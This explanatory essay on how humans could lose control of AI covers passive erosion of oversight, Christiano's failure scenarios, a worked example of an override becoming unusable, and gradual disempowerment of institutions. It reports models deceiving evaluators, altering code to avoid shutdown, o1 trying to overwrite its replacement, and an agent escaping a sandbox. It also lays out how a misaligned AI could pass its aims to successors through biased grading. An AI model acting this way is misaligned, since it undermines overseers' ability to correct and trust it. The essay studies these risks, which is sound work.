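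There is no clear point at which governments lose the option. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody can predict exactly what a new model will be able to do. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early, even if the danger is not yet obvious.

Dependence on AI makes a halt harder politically. A halt would immediately hurt people who use AI at work or for companionship, and investors who have paid for data centres expecting progress to continue. The danger it would prevent is uncertain and may be years away. Barnett's scheme would reduce this harm by letting people keep using existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous. But if an existing model turned out to be the danger, governments would have to switch off a system people already relied on.

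## Losing control with no breach at all

People can come to rely on an AI this heavily while every machine, permission and monitor works as its owners intended. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, as summarised in a briefing from the UK's House of Lords Library, described a passive loss of control in which people stop exercising proper oversight. They may find an AI's decisions too opaque, complex or fast to follow, they may trust automated decisions too much, or competition may push them to automate more than they can supervise. In active loss of control, the AI itself undermines people's control.

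Discussions sometimes mix active and passive loss of control. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili describes loss of control in 2026 as a "gradual erosion of human oversight that's already happening". But the examples given are of active resistance, with models in research settings deceiving evaluators or changing code to avoid a shutdown. Evidence of passive loss has to come from people's behaviour, such as what they have stopped checking and what they can no longer do without the AI.

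### Christiano's slow and sudden failures

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early account of both forms in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought catastrophe would probably not come from a malicious AI taking its makers by surprise.

In the slow version, people lose control because some goals are easier to measure than others. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as winning someone's vote or reducing reported crimes, but badly for helping a voter decide wisely or actually preventing crime. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expected the measurable goals to prevail. Police forces might reduce complaints by hiding their own failures. Investors might own increasingly profitable companies while their advisers misled them about what the money was achieving. People would correct some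 of this at first, but later the corrections would also depend on automated trial and error. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

The sudden version involves AI systems that seek influence. Training favours systems that score well, and a system that sought influence would try to score well because people give more responsibility to systems that perform. Choosing the systems that seem most trustworthy would favour those best at seeming trustworthy. Influence-seeking systems would begin by being useful, for instance by giving sensible advice so that people consulted them more often. Christiano mostly expected this to end in a visible breakdown, but he also described a bloodless ending in which military leaders with "nominal authority" over automated forces one day issue an order and the forces ignore it.

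Christiano admitted that he did not know how often training would produce such systems. His essay contains arguments but no data, so it's best to look for evidence on each possible route to this kind of outcome separately.

### Decisions that nobody can check or reverse

Delegation usually starts well, with an AI making proposals and someone who knows the work rejecting the bad ones. If nearly all the proposals are good, that person checks fewer and the AI takes on more, until it makes more decisions than anyone could review. The people who used to make those decisions change jobs or get out of practice. A manager could still overrule any single decision, but would not know which one was wrong or what to do instead.

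Psychologists studied parts of this process long before modern AI. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which examines how people oversee AI agents, draws on Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". Automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the experience they need when the automation fails. Later research found that people monitor automation less when it is reliable.

Agents can also work faster than people can review what they do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in well before anything visibly fails. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of their agents' safeguards. People who see many requests for confirmation start approving them without scrutiny. But the same document cites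 Anthropic's measurements of real use, which suggest that experienced users keep supervising their agents but do it differently, approving more actions automatically and interrupting more often.

Claude now writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The team still checks changes through automated tests, AI reviews, and human approval that depends on how risky a change is, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026).

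Large programs were too complex for any one person to understand long before AI, so the lack of a mental model is weak evidence that people have lost control of the code. A better test would be whether the team could still find and fix a serious fault without Claude's help.

### When an override stops being usable

Suppose an AI company lets an AI decide how many chips each research team gets and how many to keep for customers. Managers can freeze the allocation at any time, but after about two weeks customers leave and projects stall. A planner takes half an hour to check one change to the allocation, and so can check 80 in a 40-hour week.

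| Time | Changes per week | Planners | Share they can check | Time needed to take over from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, first year | 40 | 4 | All | None |
| July, first year | 2,000 | 4 | 16% | A few days |
| March, second year | 2,000 | 1 | 4% | Six weeks |
| October, second year | 2,000 | 0 | None | Four months |

In January the AI only makes suggestions. By July it has saved so much money that the company lets it act alone, and the planners check a sample of its actions. The following March, three of the four planners move to other jobs because there is little left for them to do, and the last one leaves before October.

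The company can really use its power to overrule the AI only if

time needed to take over ≤ time it can manage without the AI

The condition holds in July, because a few days is less than two weeks, but it fails in March. The override therefore stops being usable when the three planners change jobs, even though the button still works and nobody has altered the software or the permissions. Nobody notices because nobody tries to use the override that month.

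In October the finance director sees that the team building monitoring tools has received fewer chips every quarter. The AI's forecasts show those chips earning more elsewhere, and the company has no one left who could make a different forecast. The director could shut the AI down, but leaves it running because the company would have to turn it back on within two weeks.

None of this requires the AI to be misaligned. If the company judges allocations by revenue per chip, monitoring tools will look wasteful, which is the kind of failure Christiano expected from measurable goals. A misaligned AI that preferred weaker monitoring could produce the same figures, so the director could not tell from them whether the AI was misaligned.

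The company could have kept the override usable by having two planners run the allocation without the AI for a week every quarter. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes similar measures, including rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task and barring anyone who benefits from an AI's output from approving it. Several of these measures keep working when a reviewer is tired or too trusting. They also cost money every quarter, and in most quarters they would find no problems.

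### How an AI's aims could outlast its weights

The AI in this example influenced which research got done. A misaligned AI in that position might shape later models so that its aims continued after the developer retired its weights.

A misaligned AI would first need people to trust it with judgements they could not easily check, such as which safety method looks promising, which training examples to keep, or how to grade another model's answers. Where several answers were defensible, it would favour the one that suited its aims. The next model would learn from the resulting data and grades and might pick up some of those aims. If people then trusted the new model with the same jobs, it could influence its successor in the same way. The old model would not need extra permissions or a hidden copy of itself, and its developer's safety measures would be running the whole time.

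Developers already give AI this opportunity. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September and speeds up development of the next model (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026). AI also does some of the checking, as in the outside review of the July break-in.

The only evidence of motive comes from tests designed to bring it out. In one, OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to overwrite its replacement with what appeared to be its own weights. A developer could detect that swap by comparing the file with a stored copy, but a slight bias across thousands of grades would be much harder to find.

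One accident suggests that behaviour can pass between models without any transfer of weights. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, defensive and occasionally manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and both entered the training data of later models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reports that a few lines of prompting could make other companies' models behave like Sydney, and that developers now usually adjust their models to prevent this.

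But Sydney is a character that a model can play when prompted, which is very different from an aim that a model pursues unasked, and no human or AI planned for it to spread. The claim that a model could deliberately pass on its aims still rests mostly on argument. Doing so would also be difficult, because the AI would have to predict how training changes another model's aims. Its developers can't do that reliably, though a more capable AI might do it better.

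### Institutions that no longer need people's work

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with a larger problem, which could arise even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. They start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. Another, which they think may matter more, is that these systems can't function without people's work. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and loyal.

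AI could make companies and governments less dependent on people. Firms that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to firms that let AI decide faster and more cheaply. Less of firms' income would then go to workers, who would have less to spend, so markets would respond less to what they wanted. Governments would draw more of their taxes from AI profits and have less reason to look after citizens' education and health. Automated police and armies would not refuse orders or side with protesters, as human ones sometimes do. Elections might continue, but governments that ignored voters would face fewer consequences.

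Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well, on welfare payments or investments, but have little say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and other basics because AI-run businesses can pay more for them.

The main real-world evidence for the mechanism comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. They need less from their citizens and tend to answer to them less. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is a thriving democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes. The comparison is limited because no government has yet been in a position to need hardly anyone's work.

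The figures available to Kulveit and colleagues in early 2025 showed little sign of the final stages. Payments for labour had stayed at around 60% of US economic output for more than a century. The later steps are therefore predictions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. A war, a financial crash or an effective ban could interrupt that progress and give people time to respond.

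### The dispute of November 2026

Some people in the AI industry already expect a handover of this kind, though not all of them welcome it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes someone at a large AI company who saw no alternative to rule by a benevolent AI once superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) exists, but added, "It's not my preferred outcome". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus" and wants people to reject it. In a lecture covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people share the intuition that the handover is inevitable but don't necessarily think it is good.

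The argument became a public dispute on November 25. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the statistics show that the cars are safer. Mills also quoted Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But Amodei has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide less well.

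Critics told Axios that this would be a slippery slope towards giving up free will. Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI leader, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people should have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He argued that even if an autocracy could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He opposes AI governing society but thinks it is often desirable for AI to complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.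 Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with his criticism of the slogans, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Axios stood by its report.

Williams (2026) does not accept the denial. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, he argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Anthropic's spokesperson had pointed to Amodei's many public remarks in favour of human control, and said the company trains Claude not to undermine oversight.

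Altman and Amodei have each called handing society over to AI a "terrible idea", and their companies both sell AI that does more and more work by itself. Amodei's distinction between doing tasks and governing is difficult to apply, because an AI that manages an AI company's computing budget also decides which research goes ahead. If AI takes on enough tasks like that, it could end up governing without anyone having decided that it should. Amodei partly allows for this, since he thinks there may have to be limits on how autonomously AI builds the next AI.

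On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They warn that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The post doesn't specify where to set the first limit or who would check that companies kept to it.

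### Is it an escape if people chose it?

A natural objection is that calling the result an escape blames a machine for what people decided, since managers sign the contracts and voters elect the governments.

The objection is right about the word "escape", because nothing leaves the data centre. It is also right about some cases. For example, passengers in a self-driving car who know how well it drives, and can tell it to stop or go somewhere else, still get where they want to go. By Chin and colleagues' definition, they have kept control of their journey.

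It works less well for the computing company, which chose to automate some routine work and later to reassign three planners, but never chose to give up its power to overrule the AI. Competition also narrows the choice, since a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose customers to one that doesn't. And if a misaligned AI has shaped the advice behind a decision, people's agreement to that decision means much less.

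Chin and colleagues point out that control always depends on who has it and at what level. If ministers choose to automate a benefits office, they may be able to replace the system whenever they like, while the people who depend on its payments have no one to argue with.

### Can institutions take the power back?

Institutions sometimes reclaim what they have delegated, or stop to reconsider. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models because an agent had escaped from a training sandbox. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This is good evidence that a company can act against its short-term interest. But the pause followed an obvious breach and interrupted the company's own research. It's much harder to withdraw a system that has never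 visibly failed and that other people need every day.

Competition makes it even harder for anyone to stop alone. In Gardels' *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that if a chief executive held back the next system until someone solved the control problem, the company would go out of business and investors would fire the chief executive. Russell says that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, want to stop but will do so only if everyone else does. Governments could arrange for everyone to stop, though Christiano expected states that slowed down alone to fall behind economically and militarily.

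Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on governments to restrain companies, and on voters to restrain governments, can move the problem from one institution to another. If AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI profits, people keep their income but depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies can also spend their AI profits on lobbying against the rules meant to restrain them. This argument shows only that checks and balances might fail. Voters who saw the danger early could demand safeguards while governments still needed their taxes.

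To detect this kind of loss of control, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends without supervision. At the computing company, both figures would have been about the same in July, when people could still take over, and the following March, when they no longer could. An auditor would have learned more by asking the planners to run the budget for a week without the AI.
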